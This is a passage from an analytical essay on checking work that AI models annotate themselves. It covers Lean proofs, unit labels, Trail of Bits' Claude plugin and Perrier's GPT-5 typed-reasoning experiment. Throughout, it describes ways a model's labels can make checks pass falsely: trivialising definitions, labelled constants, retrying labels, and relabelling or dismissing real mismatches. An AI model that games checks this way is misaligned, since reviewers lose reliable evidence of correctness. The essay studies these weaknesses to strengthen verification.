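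Klein and Nipkow proved, for a reduced version of Java, that if the verifier accepts a program with any map, a verifier that infers the types itself would accept it too. Their machine-checked proof assumes nothing about where the map came from. They also proved the converse, that every program the type-inferring verifier accepts has a map that works, which rules out a verifier that is safe only because it rejects everything.

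Compilers do make mistakes. OpenJDK's *javac produces class that does not pass verifier* (2025) records a fault in versions 24 to 26 of the standard Java compiler. As the title indicates, the verifier caught the fault by rejecting the compiler's output.

### Evidence for a claim, and the claim itself

An invariant or a stack map is evidence for a claim that somebody else has fixed. Let *w* be the work, *A* the annotation and *S* the claim, for instance that the program reads only positions 0 to 9. The guarantee is:

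$$\text{for every } A:\quad \text{check}(w, A)\ \text{passes} \;\Rightarrow\; S(w)$$

*A* doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the claim is the same whichever invariant the producer sends. The producer can try a million invariants and send the one that passes, and the receiver is still safe.

A unit label or a specification is often the claim itself. A pass then guarantees only that the work agrees with *A*, so changing *A* changes what a pass means. For instance, relabelling the ballistics program in feet made the claim false, but the check still passed. Harm is possible here if the author can try a million annotations, because the author may well find one that fits the work even if the work is wrong.

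We can tell the two cases apart by imagining the annotation deleted. A Java method without its stack map still either respects its types or doesn't. But without its unit labels, or any documentation that gives the units, the ballistics program contains no claim about metres that could be right or wrong.

The same kind of label can be harmless or harmful. Suppose a library's documentation gives the units for the mistaken formula `v = t / x` from earlier, with `x` in metres, `t` in seconds and `v` in metres per second. The formula conflicts with these units, and a model can't remove the conflict by labelling intermediate variables, because each label only adds an equation, and adding an equation never makes an unsolvable set solvable. At worst, the model's labels can cause a false alarm.

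Labels on constants are more dangerous, because they can make a wrong equation balance. If the model writes `v = (t / x) * 1` in F# and labels the 1 "metres squared per second squared", the formula passes even with all three anchors in place. The checker accepts a constant's unit without verifying it, as it does the "unreachable" label. Anyone reviewing a model's unit labels should probably look at the labelled constants first.

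### Theorem provers

In a theorem prover such as Lean, the formal statement is the claim and the proof is the evidence. A small program called the kernel checks the proof, so it doesn't matter whether a mathematician or a model wrote it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* says Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement".

Suppose a model has to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and its file defines a prime as any odd number. The proof takes one line, because 2k = 1 + (2k − 1), and the kernel correctly accepts it. A reader who doesn't look up the definition will think the model has proved something much harder.

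The manual distinguishes honest attempts at a proof from "malicious" ones, and it counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. For these it recommends a tool called comparator. Someone trustworthy writes a *challenge* file containing the statement and its definitions but no proof. The author of the proof then submits a *solution* file. Comparator checks that the statement and every definition it uses match the challenge exactly, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts the proof. In the strictest setting, several independently written kernels must accept it.

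The ban on extra axioms is important because an axiom is another assertion that the checker accepts without proof. An author who could add axioms freely could add the theorem itself as an axiom.

Comparator would catch the false definition of a prime if the challenge contained the usual one. If the same model had also written the challenge, with the same false definition, the two files would match and the theorem would still be trivial. The Lean Language Reference lists human error in the challenge among the risks that remain, and when models write the formal statements, their errors belong on that list too.

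In *Checking large AI generated projects*, Rute (2025) raised this problem after an AI system called Gauss produced a proof of a strong form of the prime number theorem. Rute listed the usual technical checks and then asked, "Is the statement correct, and how does one know?" *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a wager on a related failure, in which a proof of a significant result passes comparator but has a subtly wrong statement or exploits a bug in Lean, and experienced Lean programmers take at least 48 hours to find the flaw.

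None of this makes the kernel's verdict less reliable. A reader who trusts the kernel can skip the proof, which may be very long, and read only the statement and its definitions, which are usually far shorter. But someone other than the proof's author has to read them.

### The linearity test

Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld devised a test that uses nothing except the answers of the program under test. We can calculate exactly what a pass establishes. In its simplest form, the program *g* takes a string of *n* bits and returns one bit. The tester picks two strings x and y at random, adds them bit by bit (with 1 + 1 = 0), and checks whether

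$$g(x) + g(y) = g(x + y)$$

A function that satisfies this for all x and y is *linear*. Moshkovitz (2016), in *Linearity Testing*, shows that every linear function on bit strings outputs 1 if some fixed set of positions contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise.

In *Linearity Testing in Characteristic Two*, Bellare, Coppersmith and colleagues show that, for bit strings, a program's chance of failing one trial is at least its distance from linearity, meaning the share of inputs on which it differs from the nearest linear function. So a program that differs from every linear function on more than 1% of inputs has less than a 1% chance of passing 500 trials.

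The proof is short. For each linear function *L*, let *w_L* be the share of inputs on which *g* agrees with *L*, minus the share on which it disagrees. The squares of these numbers add up to 1, and the chance of passing one trial is

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \sum_L w_L^3$$

The squares of the *w_L* add up to 1, so the sum of their cubes can't exceed the largest *w_L*. The chance of passing is therefore at most ½ + ½ max *w_L*, which is the share of inputs on which *g* agrees with the nearest linear function.

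However, the nearest linear function may not be the intended one. Suppose a program should report whether the first seven bits of an eight-bit string contain an odd number of ones, but its author checks only the first six. The program is still linear, so it passes every trial. It gives the wrong answer whenever the seventh bit is 1, which is half of the time, so it is no more accurate than a coin toss. The same is true of any wrong linear function, because two different linear functions always disagree on exactly half of the inputs.

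Outside information has to determine which linear function the program should compute. Moshkovitz's proof shows that the correct output for a string with a single 1 reveals whether that 1's position belongs in the set, so eight such trusted outputs, one for each position, are enough to identify one of the 256 linear functions on eight bits. In the example, the trusted output for 00000010 alone would expose the mistake.

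*A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) describes how Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld combined such tests with a method for correcting programs that pass. The method computes the output for x as g(x + r) + g(r), where *g* is the program and r is a random string. If *g* differs from a linear function on 1% of inputs, this gives that function's value at least 98% of the time. But if *g* is close to the wrong linear function, the method usually gives the wrong function's value, even on the few inputs where that function is wrong and *g* is right.

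The tester chooses the claim to check, which is that the program is close to linear, so the theorem holds no matter how dishonest the program's author is. But the theorem requires that each of the program's answers not depend on the tester's other questions. A program that could see all three strings could return random bits for x and y, then return the sum of those bits for x + y. It would pass every trial without computing any function. A model that labels the steps of an argument in order is in a similar position, since it can see its earlier labels when it writes the later ones.

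### A probability model with shared errors

When a model's annotation is itself the claim, no theorem rules out a false acceptance, so we need to estimate how often one occurs. Four numbers are enough for a simple model:

- *p* is the share of work that is wrong before the check.
- *d* is the detection rate, the chance that the check fails on wrong work if the annotation is right.
- *a* is the false-alarm rate, the chance that the check fails on right work.
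- *c* is the share of errors that the author copies into the annotation.

Assume that a copied error always passes. The chance that wrong work passes is then c + (1 − c)(1 − d), and Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{p\,[c+(1-c)(1-d)]}{p\,[c+(1-c)(1-d)]+(1-p)(1-a)}$$

Suppose that p = 0.2, d = 0.95 and a = 0.05. These values are illustrative. Out of 1,000 pieces of work, 200 are wrong and 800 are right:

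| Share of errors copied (*c*) | Wrong work that passes | Right work that passes | Work that fails | Chance of error after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 760 | 230 | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 105 | 760 | 135 | 12% |
| 1 | 200 | 760 | 40 | 21% |

If the annotations' author copies none of the errors, passing the check cuts the chance of error from 20% to 1.3%. If the author copies half of them, the chance after a pass is still 12%. Raising the checker's detection rate from 95% to 100% would lower that only to 11.6%, whereas halving the share of copied errors would lower it to 7%.

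If the author copies every error, a pass slightly raises the chance that the work is wrong, from 20% to 21%, because the copied errors always pass while some correct work fails through false alarms. All 40 failures in the bottom row are correct work.

The overall pass rate rises from 77% in the top row to 96% in the bottom row, although the work is equally good in both. Judging annotators by how often the work passes would therefore lead to choosing the worst one.

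The model depends on several assumptions, some of them doubtful. One is that the author gets only one attempt. An author that sees the checker's verdict can change its labels and try again. If there is no deliberate copying, but the author leaves the work unchanged and has ten independent chances to find labels that pass, wrong work gets through 40% of the time, and the chance of error after a pass rises from 1.3% to about 9%. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, and an author that read the error messages might find passing labels sooner.

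The detection rate of 95% is also high for a unit check. If 30% of errors are ones that no unit label could reveal, such as wrong constants or wrong signs, *d* can't exceed 0.7, and the chance of error after a pass is at least 7% even with no copying.

In the model, all errors are also equally likely to be copied. Authors probably rarely repeat a typing mistake in the annotation, but usually repeat a misunderstanding of the task. Suppose half of the 200 errors are typing mistakes, which authors never copy, and half are misunderstandings, which they always copy. The average *c* is 0.5, as in the middle row, but 100 of the 105 errors that pass are misunderstandings. A second reader likely to misunderstand the task in the same way would be little help with those.

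A copied error doesn't always pass the check. In the array example, the check caught the error because the policy contained the true length. Each anchor that bears on an error gives the check another chance to catch it, so anchors lower the effective value of *c*. Measuring that value requires experiments on particular models and tasks.

Finally, the model assumes that writing annotations leaves the work unchanged, but an author who has to state the unit of every quantity may notice mistakes. If that lowered the error rate from 20% to 10%, only about 10% of the passed work would be wrong, even if the annotations repeated every remaining error. Labelling would then be worth the effort, although passing the check would still be no evidence that a particular piece of work was right.

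## Experiments on labelling existing code with units

Annotators who label somebody else's code can misread it or trust a misleading hint in it, but they can't carry over a mistake they made when writing it. Experiments with programmers have measured how often people choose the wrong unit and how much a suggestion influences their choice. Trail of Bits' plugin uses a language model to label existing code with units, and the firm has published figures on how many known unit errors the plugin finds.

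### People choosing units for unfamiliar code

Ore and colleagues took 20 samples of C++ code from open-source robotics projects, highlighted one variable in each, and asked 71 programmers for its unit. The programmers chose from a menu of 21 options: 19 common units, "no units" and "other". Some questions came with the correct unit as a suggestion, some with a wrong unit picked at random from the menu, and some with no suggestion. Each suggestion came with a warning that it might be wrong.

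Without a suggestion, the programmers were right 51% of the time, and a correct answer took them 136 seconds on average. A correct suggestion raised accuracy to 73%, and a wrong one lowered it to 28%:

| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 89% | 82% | 36% |
| Medium | 51% | 77% | 28% |
| Hard | 17% | 50% | 23% |
| All | 51% | 73% | 28% |

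The researchers sorted the questions by difficulty using the answers in the first column. A question that got lucky answers there counted as easy and would tend to do worse in the other columns, so the bottom row is the most reliable. A wrong suggestion raised the chance of a wrong answer from 49% to 72%, a factor of about 1.5. The researchers write that it multiplies the risk by 2.66, but that figure is an odds ratio.

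Ore and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and required them to pass a short test first. Fewer than a third of those who finished the test passed. Of the 71 who took part, 53 had less than a year's experience with robotics or similar systems. More experienced participants did no better, but only three had more than five years in the field, too few to settle whether experience helps. The researchers expect trained developers, or the people who wrote the code, to score higher, which seems likely.

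Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that human annotations are correct. The study's answer key probably contains a mistake, although at least two of the researchers reviewed every sample. For a variable named `angular_velocity_covariance`, the key gives radians per second squared, the unit of angular acceleration. A covariance of angular velocities is an average of products of two angular velocities, so its unit should be radians squared per second squared. Only one of the six people who answered this question without a suggestion agreed with the key. Scoring a model against such a key would mark some correct answers wrong.

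The participants also explained their choices. Among the answers given without a suggestion:

| Main clue | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The variable's name alone | 36 | 35 |
| Names together with the arithmetic | 20 | 5 |
| Comments in the code | 11 | 3 |

The remaining answers mostly came from people who had decided that the variable had no unit, and they were usually wrong.

Names were the most common clue, but people who relied on them alone were right only about half the time. One participant wrote, "At least I hope 'torque' is referring to torque." A gyroscope measures rotation, but according to the key, the variable `gyro_z` was in metres per second squared, a unit of straight-line acceleration. Two of six unaided participants got it right. If a programmer misunderstands a quantity and names it accordingly, an outside annotator who trusts the name will repeat the error, even if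 the two have never spoken.

Inferring units from the arithmetic was more accurate, with 20 out of 25 right, although people may have done this mainly where it was easy. But a unit inferred from a line of code can't contradict that line. A name is at least partly separate evidence, so if the name is right, a label based on it can expose a mistake in the arithmetic.

Taking units from library definitions avoids both problems but covers few variables. Ore and colleagues ran an automatic tool that takes its units from the documented message formats of a robotics library. It suggested a unit for only 7 of the 20 variables, and 5 of those 7 matched the answer key.

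### Reviewing a suggested unit

People gave 137 answers after seeing a wrong suggestion. They chose the correct unit in 39, repeated the suggestion in 30, and chose a different wrong unit in 68. Those 68 are about half of the answers, almost the same as the error rate without a suggestion. So accuracy fell by about the share of answers that repeated the suggestion.

The wrong suggestions were random, so some would have been absurd, such as lux (a unit of illumination) for a distance. A language model's wrong suggestions are usually more plausible, and a reviewer may well copy them more often.

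We can use these figures to estimate what happens when a person reviews units that a model has proposed. If the model is right in a share *q* of cases, then

$$\text{accuracy after review} = 0.73\,q + 0.28\,(1-q)$$

Reviewed labels are more accurate than the unaided 51% when *q* is above about 0.51, which agrees with Ore and colleagues' advice to suggest a unit only when the tool is more than 50% confident. But if the model is right 90% of the time, the reviewed labels are right only about 68% of the time, so these reviewers would do better to accept every label. They would correct 28% of the model's wrong labels but also replace 27% of its right ones, which are nine times as common. Professional auditors who knew the code would surely do better. Still, human review is weak evidence that the labels are right unless we know how well the reviewer labels code unaided.

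Ore, Detweiler and Elbaum ran a larger study with 97 developers, *An Empirical Study on Type Annotations* (2021). Accuracy without suggestions was again 51%, and a correct annotation again took about two minutes. Suggestions didn't slow people down. A single suggestion had a strong effect on accuracy, helping when it was right and hurting when it was wrong. Showing three suggestions kept the benefit without the harm, possibly because someone who sees three options has to return to the code to choose between them. A tool could therefore offer a reviewer several candidate units instead of one, though this would presumably help less if all of them came from the same misreading.

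Experience may not do much to stop reviewers from being misled by work that has passed a check. The US National Science Foundation's page for *An Empirical Study on Type Annotations* also carries the abstract of an experiment in which 40 developers, with a median of six years' experience, fixed bugs in Java programs. Some of them saw "deceptive" patches, which were wrong but passed every available test. These patches lowered the odds of a successful fix by 65%, and the researchers found no significant difference between novices and experienced developers. The developers were not labelling units, but their task was closer to that of a reviewer whose model has produced work that already passed a check.

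### The Trail of Bits plugin

In March 2026 Trail of Bits released a plugin that has the language model Claude add units to existing code and then look for conflicts. It is mainly for financial programs on blockchains, which developers often write in Solidity. Solidity's compiler doesn't check units, so the plugin puts its labels in comments.

A typical label is `D27{UoA/tok}`. The part in braces is the unit, here units of account (such as dollars) per token. `D27` means that the program stores the number multiplied by 10²⁷, a common way to represent fractions with whole numbers. *Dimensional Analysis Plugin*, by Coriolan Pinhas and Benjamin Samuels of Trail of Bits, includes a line that multiplies the price of the token on sale by 10²⁷ and divides by the price of the token that the buyer pays with. The labels give

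$$\frac{\mathrm{UoA/sellTok}}{\mathrm{UoA/buyTok}}=\mathrm{buyTok/sellTok}, \qquad 27+27-27=27$$

The scale therefore behaves like one more exponent. If the programmer had left out the factor of 10²⁷, the result would have had scale 0 and conflicted with its label. An ordinary unit check would miss this mistake. If the programmer had swapped the two prices, the unit would have been inverted. The check catches this swap only because the labels distinguish the two tokens. If both prices had the label `UoA/tok`, the units would cancel in either order and the swap would pass the check.

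The plugin works in four phases. Each one uses *subagents*, separate runs of a model with their own instructions:

1. **Vocabulary.** One subagent finds the files that contain relevant arithmetic. Another draws up a list of units for the project from its names, interfaces and recurring patterns, and saves the list to a file.
2. **Anchor annotations.** Several subagents label stored variables, function arguments and complicated formulas. Despite the name, these labels are anchors in the earlier sense only where they come from something outside the code, such as the ERC-4626 standard. Many will come from variable names, the clue that misled Ore's participants.
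3. **Propagation.** More subagents extend the labels through the arithmetic and between functions. They mark each new label as certain, inferred or uncertain, record mismatches, and try to repair labels that were too general.
4. **Validation.** A subagent for each file looks for mismatches in assignments, arithmetic and function calls. It also confirms or rejects the mismatches from the third phase and ranks the findings by severity.

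In *Dimensional Analysis*, the plugin's instructions published by Trail of Bits, model subagents both label the code with units and compare the labels. The controller that assigns their work and tracks their progress is also a model. Trail of Bits write that the plugin "flags mismatches mechanically", which would more fairly describe CamFort, which Danish and colleagues built as an ordinary program. The header reproduced in *Dimensional Analysis Skill* lists tools for reading, writing and searching files, managing to-do lists and starting subagents, but no unit checker. Pinhas and Samuels mention one program for analysing Solidity code, slither-mcp, as an optional extra.

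So the model both annotates the code and checks the annotations, and if a developer runs the plugin on code that Claude wrote, the model has written the code too. The subagents have separate instructions, but they share a vocabulary and may well miss the same errors. A program could do the checking instead. In *LAMeD* (2025), for instance, a language model annotates the functions in existing code, and a conventional analysis program then uses those annotations to search for memory leaks (memory that a program fails to release). A program that compared the plugin's labels would apply the rules of unit algebra without mistakes.

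Trail of Bits tested the plugin on unit mismatches it had found in several unpublished audits, with ten samples per codebase. The plugin's *recall*, the share of known issues it found, was 93% (standard deviation 12%), compared with 50% (standard deviation 20%) for a plain prompt. This is good evidence that asking a model to write down units helps it find unit errors. Because the audits were unpublished, the model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training, but nobody outside the firm can repeat the test.

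The announcement doesn't specify the number of codebases or issues, the wording of the plain prompt, or whether the standard deviation describes variation between runs or between codebases. It also doesn't give the *precision*, the share of reported problems that were real. Recall is hard to interpret without precision, because a tool that flagged every line would have a recall of 100%.

The missing precision makes a reported mismatch harder to interpret than a pass. Suppose that 20% of files contain a unit error and that the plugin flags 93% of those. If it never flags a correct file, 1.7% of the files that pass contain an error, and so does every flagged file. If it flags half of the correct files, the error rate among files that pass rises only to 3.4%, but the rate among flagged files falls to 32%.

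The benchmark also included only errors that unit labels can expose. In the earlier formula, *f* was zero and *s* was about 0.07. Most real collections of bugs would have a much higher *f*. Trail of Bits show the plugin's labels on code from Balancer, a trading system. The code has one formula for prices below a peak and another for prices above it, each with its own slope, but the plugin gives both lines the same label. If a programmer swapped the two slopes, the labels would not conflict.

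The value of *s* comes from code that clients had submitted for audit, which the plugin's model presumably didn't write. The value may be higher for the model's own code, but the benchmark provides no evidence on that.

### Changing a label to remove a mismatch

The propagation phase is reasonably built on the assumption that some mismatches come from bad labels. Trail of Bits explain that a subagent sometimes can't determine what unit a function's argument should have without reading the function, so it guesses or picks a label that is too general. The plugin then tries to repair the label and flags the mismatch only if it can't.

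Suppose a function takes a price, and the first subagent labels it `UoA/tok` because it hasn't determined which token the price is for. The program calls the function with the price of the token on sale, `UoA/sellTok`, so the labels don't match. A second subagent finds that the function multiplies the price by an amount of the token on sale. Changing the label to `UoA/sellTok` is then a correction, because the evidence for it comes from inside the function.

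Now suppose that the function multiplies the price by an amount of the other token, the one the buyer pays with. Then the caller has a real bug, because it passed the wrong price. If the subagent changes the label to `UoA/sellTok` to match what the caller passed, the mismatch at the call disappears. A mismatch should then appear inside the function, where the price and the amount now refer to different tokens. But if the amount has only the general label `tok`, a subagent might change that label to match too, and the labels would no longer show the bug.

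Finding a repair that works is no evidence that the label was wrong, because there is almost always one available. Take the mistaken formula `v = t / x` again, with x in metres, t in seconds and v in metres per second. Any one of three changes makes the labels agree:

- v in seconds per metre
- t in metres squared per second
- x in seconds squared per metre

The second and third look absurd for a time and a distance, but seconds per metre is a valid unit, similar to the minutes per mile that runners use. A model looking for a plausible repair could easily choose it instead of correcting the formula.

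A useful test is whether someone could have justified the new label without seeing the mismatch, using documentation, a standard, or other uses of the same variable. A label isn't justified just because it makes the units on the line balance.

An older system, *TypeWriter* (2019), repairs labels in this way on purpose. A neural network predicts a ranked list of types for each argument and result in a program. The system inserts the top predictions, and if the type checker reports an error, it tries lower-ranked ones. In one example, it first labels a function's result as text, gets an error, and switches to "text or nothing". The new label is correct if the programmer meant the function to return nothing when it finds no match, but if the missing result were a bug, the label would hide it. The method makes sense for adding types to code that already works, but it is risky for finding bugs.

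A real finding can also be lost at a second point in the plugin, when a subagent validates the mismatches from the previous phase. If the subagent rejects a mismatch, *Dimensional Analysis* instructs the controller to note it as a false positive and leave it out of the final counts. Some rejections are correct. Trail of Bits give the example of a formula that adds amounts of two different tokens. This is normally meaningless, but the trading system Curve does it in its "stable pools", where it is acceptable because the tokens have nearly equal value. A model that knew about stable pools could correctly dismiss the error that a strict program would report.

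A later version of Trail of Bits' *Dimensional Analysis* lists excuses that the model should reject, including "It's just a ratio" and "The tests pass", to make bad dismissals less likely. It also directs the model to guess uncertain units, flag the uncertainty and continue without waiting for human approval. The template for the final summary has a count of resolved uncertainties but no list of changed labels. Without a list of the old labels, the new ones and the reasons for the changes, it's hard for a reviewer to check the repairs or know how many real errors they remove from the findings. The 93% recall suggests that the repair phase removed few in the benchmark, but the benchmark used errors that human auditors had already recognised in other people's code.

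### Units written by the developers themselves

The plugin's notation comes from Reserve Protocol, a financial project whose developers write units into their own Solidity code. According to the project's style guide, *solidity style*, they track the units of variables and "many intermediate expressions" in comments. The notation can be fine-grained. For example, a `q` before a token's name means the smallest indivisible amount of that token.

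Trail of Bits call these comments "a textbook best practice", though the firm isn't a neutral judge, since Reserve was a client (Trail of Bits, *Reserve Protocol*, 2022). But the developers do have an advantage over an outside annotator, because they know what they meant a variable to hold and don't have to infer it from a name. Like any author, they can still make shared errors.

*A New Approach to Evaluating Nullability Inference Tools* reports that developers who added Java labels stating whether a value may be missing to their own code also changed what their programs did, so that the labels would pass the type checker. Experiments that erase such labels and have a tool restore them therefore overestimate how well the tool would do on code that had never been labelled. The same would probably be true of a test that erased Reserve's comments and had the plugin recover them.

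Labels written by the developers didn't prevent a serious unit error in Reserve's code. Code4rena's *Reserve Protocol* (2023) reports the results of a contest in which outside reviewers searched for vulnerabilities. Its first high-risk finding concerns a function called `_underlyingRefPerTok`. The function's name indicates a rate in reference units per token, and the documentation gives the reference unit as ETH, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. But the function returned a rate in staked ETH, which owners have locked up and need several days to withdraw, so its price can differ from that of ETH.

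A check that trusted the function's name would have missed the error. To catch it, somebody had to treat ETH and staked ETH as different units and find out which one the outside source supplied. Curve's formula is acceptable because it treats two tokens as interchangeable, but doing that here was the mistake. A model that dismissed the mismatch because both were "really ETH" would have removed a correct finding.

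The plugin's labels look just like Reserve's, and Trail of Bits recommend that developers save them permanently in the code, along with the list of units. This can help people understand a complicated project, but a later reader may not be able to tell a developer's statement of intent from a model's guess. The plugin also reuses a saved list if it appears usable and belongs to the right project, so if the first run treated ETH and staked ETH as one unit, later runs would start from the same mistake. Recording who wrote each label, and on what evidence, would let later readers decide how far to trust it.

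## An experiment in which a model labels its own reasoning with types and units

Unlike Trail of Bits' benchmark, which used code other people had written, Perrier's October 2025 experiment has a model solve a problem and label its own steps with types and units. A program then does most of the checking. Runs that passed the checks were correct far more often than runs that failed, but the unit check can explain only a small part of the difference.

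### From problem to vote

Models usually do better on maths problems if they write out their reasoning before answering. Researchers call this written reasoning a *chain of thought*. Perrier had OpenAI's GPT-5 write it as a small program:

1. GPT-5 lists the *premises* (the numbers given in the problem, each with a unit), the operations that combine them, and the answer.
2. A checker builds a graph that links each operation to the values it uses and the value it produces.
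3. The checker scores the graph, and a *gate*, which is a set of minimum scores, accepts or rejects the run.
4. After three runs, the accepted ones vote and the most common answer wins. If the gate rejects all three, the method gives no answer.

The checker is an ordinary program, except that it calls GPT-5 to classify steps that its own rules don't recognise. The gates use these measures:

- **Evidence validity** is the share of steps that have the inputs they need, such as two numbers for an addition.
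- **Unit validity** is the share of arithmetic operations that obey the unit rules.
- **Path** records whether a chain of operations leads from the premises to the answer.

The *relaxed* gate requires a path and at least 30% evidence validity, and doesn't check units. The *strict* gate requires a path, at least 80% on both evidence validity and unit validity, and "numeric consistency", which presumably means that each stated result follows from its operation. A single unit error brings unit validity below 80% in a program with four or fewer operations, so the strict gate rejects the run, but a program with five operations can still pass with one unit error.

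### Results on 199 problems

Perrier tested the method on 199 problems from GSM8K, a widely used collection of grade-school word problems. GPT-5 got 19.6% right when it answered without written reasoning. The typed method got 69.8% right with the relaxed gate and 54.3% with the strict one.

These percentages count a missing answer as wrong. With the relaxed gate, the method answered 140 questions and got 139 right. With the strict gate, it answered 112 and got 108 right. Almost all of the shortfall therefore comes from questions the method left unanswered. The strict gate did not make the final answers more reliable here, although the difference between one error and four is too small to conclude much from.

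The effect of the gates is clearer in the counts of individual runs:

| Gate | Right runs accepted | Wrong runs accepted | Accuracy of accepted runs | Accuracy of rejected runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | 511 of 762 (67%) | 75 of 438 (17%) | 87.2% | 40.9% |
| Strict | 471 of 762 (62%) | 43 of 438 (10%) | 91.6% | 42.4% |

A right run was about 6.3 times as likely as a wrong one to pass the strict gate. By Bayes' rule, a pass lowered the chance of error from 36.5% to 8.4%, so a check on self-annotated work can be good evidence that the work is right. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, where models wrote specifications for other people's programs, a right program was only 2.7 times as likely as a wrong one to pass.

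However, the run counts don't fit the rest of the experiment. They add up to 1,200, but 199 questions with three runs each make only 597. The relaxed gate accepted 586 runs, but 140 questions could supply at most 420. The table must include runs from outside the main comparison, so its figures should be treated as approximate.

A pass also applies only to the program, which may differ from the reasoning GPT-5 would give in ordinary language. Perrier compared the two and found that in 19% of cases fewer than half of the program's operations matched the prose.

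### How much the unit check contributed

Any run that passes the strict gate also passes the relaxed one, so the difference between the gates limits how much the unit check could have added. The strict gate's extra conditions removed 72 runs, of which 32 were wrong and 40 were right. This still lowered the error rate among accepted runs from 12.8% to 8.4%, because wrong runs were much rarer than right ones among those the relaxed gate accepted. The unit check was only one of the extra conditions, so it caught at most 32 of the 75 wrong runs that the relaxed gate had let through. The relaxed gate, which has no unit check, had already rejected the other 363 wrong runs.

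Perrier also varied the unit threshold while keeping the rest of the strict gate fixed. As the threshold rose, the accepted runs became more accurate and fewer questions had an accepted run. This suggests that the unit check helped the gate select accurate runs, though it doesn't show how the check would perform alone.

The relaxed gate may mostly have detected unfinished output. Perrier mentions that GPT-5's responses were often cut off at the length limit, and a program that stops halfway has no path to an answer. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (Dip, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) shows how useful it is to detect this. It reports results for a much smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems. The model hit the length limit on 38 problems and got 6 of those right. Rejecting every unfinished response would have removed 32 of the model's 87 wrong answers and 6 of its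 1,232 right ones, without using any labels.

The same small model got 93.4% of the problems right with ordinary written reasoning and no check. That makes 19.6% a very weak baseline for GPT-5, and most of the gain to 69.8% may come from letting GPT-5 write out its steps. A fairer baseline would be a vote among three ordinary chains of thought.

Perrier tried removing parts of the relaxed method one at a time:

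| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full relaxed method | 69.8% |
| Without the path requirement | 52.3% |
| Without type checking | 41.2% |
| All runs vote, with no gate | 35.7% |

The drop to 41.2% can't measure the effect of the unit check, because the relaxed gate doesn't have one. The last row is also hard to reconcile with the run counts, in which 63.5% of all runs were right. If every question had three runs, at least two of the three would be right for at least 45% of questions, however the errors were distributed, so the two figures can't both describe the same sets of three runs.

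A better control would keep the structured format and remove only the types. *Typed Inference Dynamics* (Mashayekhi, 2026) made this kind of comparison on 134 hard competition problems. A model proposed typed changes to a record of its reasoning, and a program rejected the malformed ones. The model reached the right answer at some point on 61 problems with this method, 60 with a lighter structured format, 53 with three plain attempts, and 36 with one attempt. The types described the structure of the reasoning rather than units, but the result gives reason to doubt that type checking caused the large gains in Perrier's experiment.

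### Counting raspberries

One of Perrier's worked examples describes a raspberry bush with 6 clusters of 20 fruit each and 67 individual fruit. GPT-5 labels all three numbers "count", multiplies 6 by 20 to get 120, adds 67, and correctly answers 187. Under the checker's rules, the product or sum of two counts is also a count, so every operation is valid and the run passes both gates.

If GPT-5 had added the three numbers and answered 93, every unit would still be "count", so unit validity would still be 100%. The reasoning would also meet the strict gate's other conditions, because each addition would have two inputs, the sums would be correct, and a path would lead from the premises to the answer.

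There are eight ways to combine three numbers with addition and multiplication if each number appears once. The "count" labels accept all eight. With finer units, 6 is in clusters, 20 is in fruit per cluster and 67 is in fruit, and the question fixes the unit of the answer as fruit:

| Formula | Answer | All labelled "count" | Finer units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 20 + 67 | 187 (right) | passes | passes |
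| 6 + 20 + 67 | 93 | passes | fails |
| 6 × 67 + 20 | 422 | passes | fails |
| 6 × (20 + 67) | 522 | passes | fails |
| 20 × 67 + 6 | 1,346 | passes | fails |
| 20 × (6 + 67) | 1,460 | passes | fails |
| 67 × (6 + 20) | 1,742 | passes | fails |
| 6 × 20 × 67 | 8,040 | passes | fails |

The algebra of exponents explains both the third and fourth columns from the left. Clusters times fruit per cluster gives fruit, which can be added to the other 67. The product of all three numbers fails because its unit is fruit squared. But if a count times a count is a count, the exponent of "count" must equal twice itself, so it must be zero. "Count" is therefore dimensionless, and all eight formulas pass when it is used as the unit.

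The label "count" is true of 20 but too coarse, so the check can wrongly accept 93 without GPT-5 making the same mistake twice. In the earlier formula, coarse labels raise *f*, the share of wrong work whose error no label of that sort can show. If "count" were the only label available, the wrong sum would pass even with a perfectly reliable annotator in place of GPT-5.

Finer units lower *f* but don't reduce it to zero. The check would still accept 6 × 20 − 67 = 53, or an answer of 120 from a model that forgot the individual fruit. A model can also make the same mistake in its labels and its calculation. If it took 20 to be the total for all the clusters, it would label it "fruit", compute 20 + 67 = 87, and pass.

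### Sixty dollars labelled as a count

In another of Perrier's examples, Joseph spends $500 in May and $60 less in June, and the task is to find the total. The program computes 500 − 60 = 440 and then 500 + 440 = 940, the correct total. But it labels the 500 "usd" and the 60 "count". Subtracting a count from dollars breaks the unit rules, so only one of the two operations is valid. The relaxed gate accepts the run, but the strict gate rejects it.

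The rejected derivation's only mistake is the label on one amount. The problem states that amount as $60, and subtracting it from $500 is correct. Perrier presents the rejection as a success because the derivation, as labelled, contains an operation that makes no sense, but it is a false alarm for anyone who wants to know whether the answer is right.

Changing the label to "usd", which the dollar sign in the problem justifies, would remove the false alarm and let the correct answer of 940 pass. With that label, the unit check would also pass wrong answers. If the model read "less" as "more", it would compute 500 + 60 = 560 and a total of 1,060, with dollars throughout. If it forgot to add the two months, it would answer 440, also in dollars.

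The checker's rules can also reject work with correct labels, because they treat division by dollars as invalid. A correct program divides dollars by dollars to find how many $3 notebooks someone can buy with $12, and the strict gate would reject it. A program that mislabelled the price as a count would not break that rule.

Finer units may not solve these problems, because they give a model more labels to get wrong. In *VerityMath*, Toh, Puduppully and Chen (2023) trained three models of about 7 billion parameters to solve GSM8K problems with short programs. The programs gave each quantity a unit, such as marbles per bag, and contained *assertions*, lines that stop the program if two units don't match. The best model's accuracy was 68.2%, compared with 70.4% when it was trained to write programs without units. The other two models did about 9 points worse with units.

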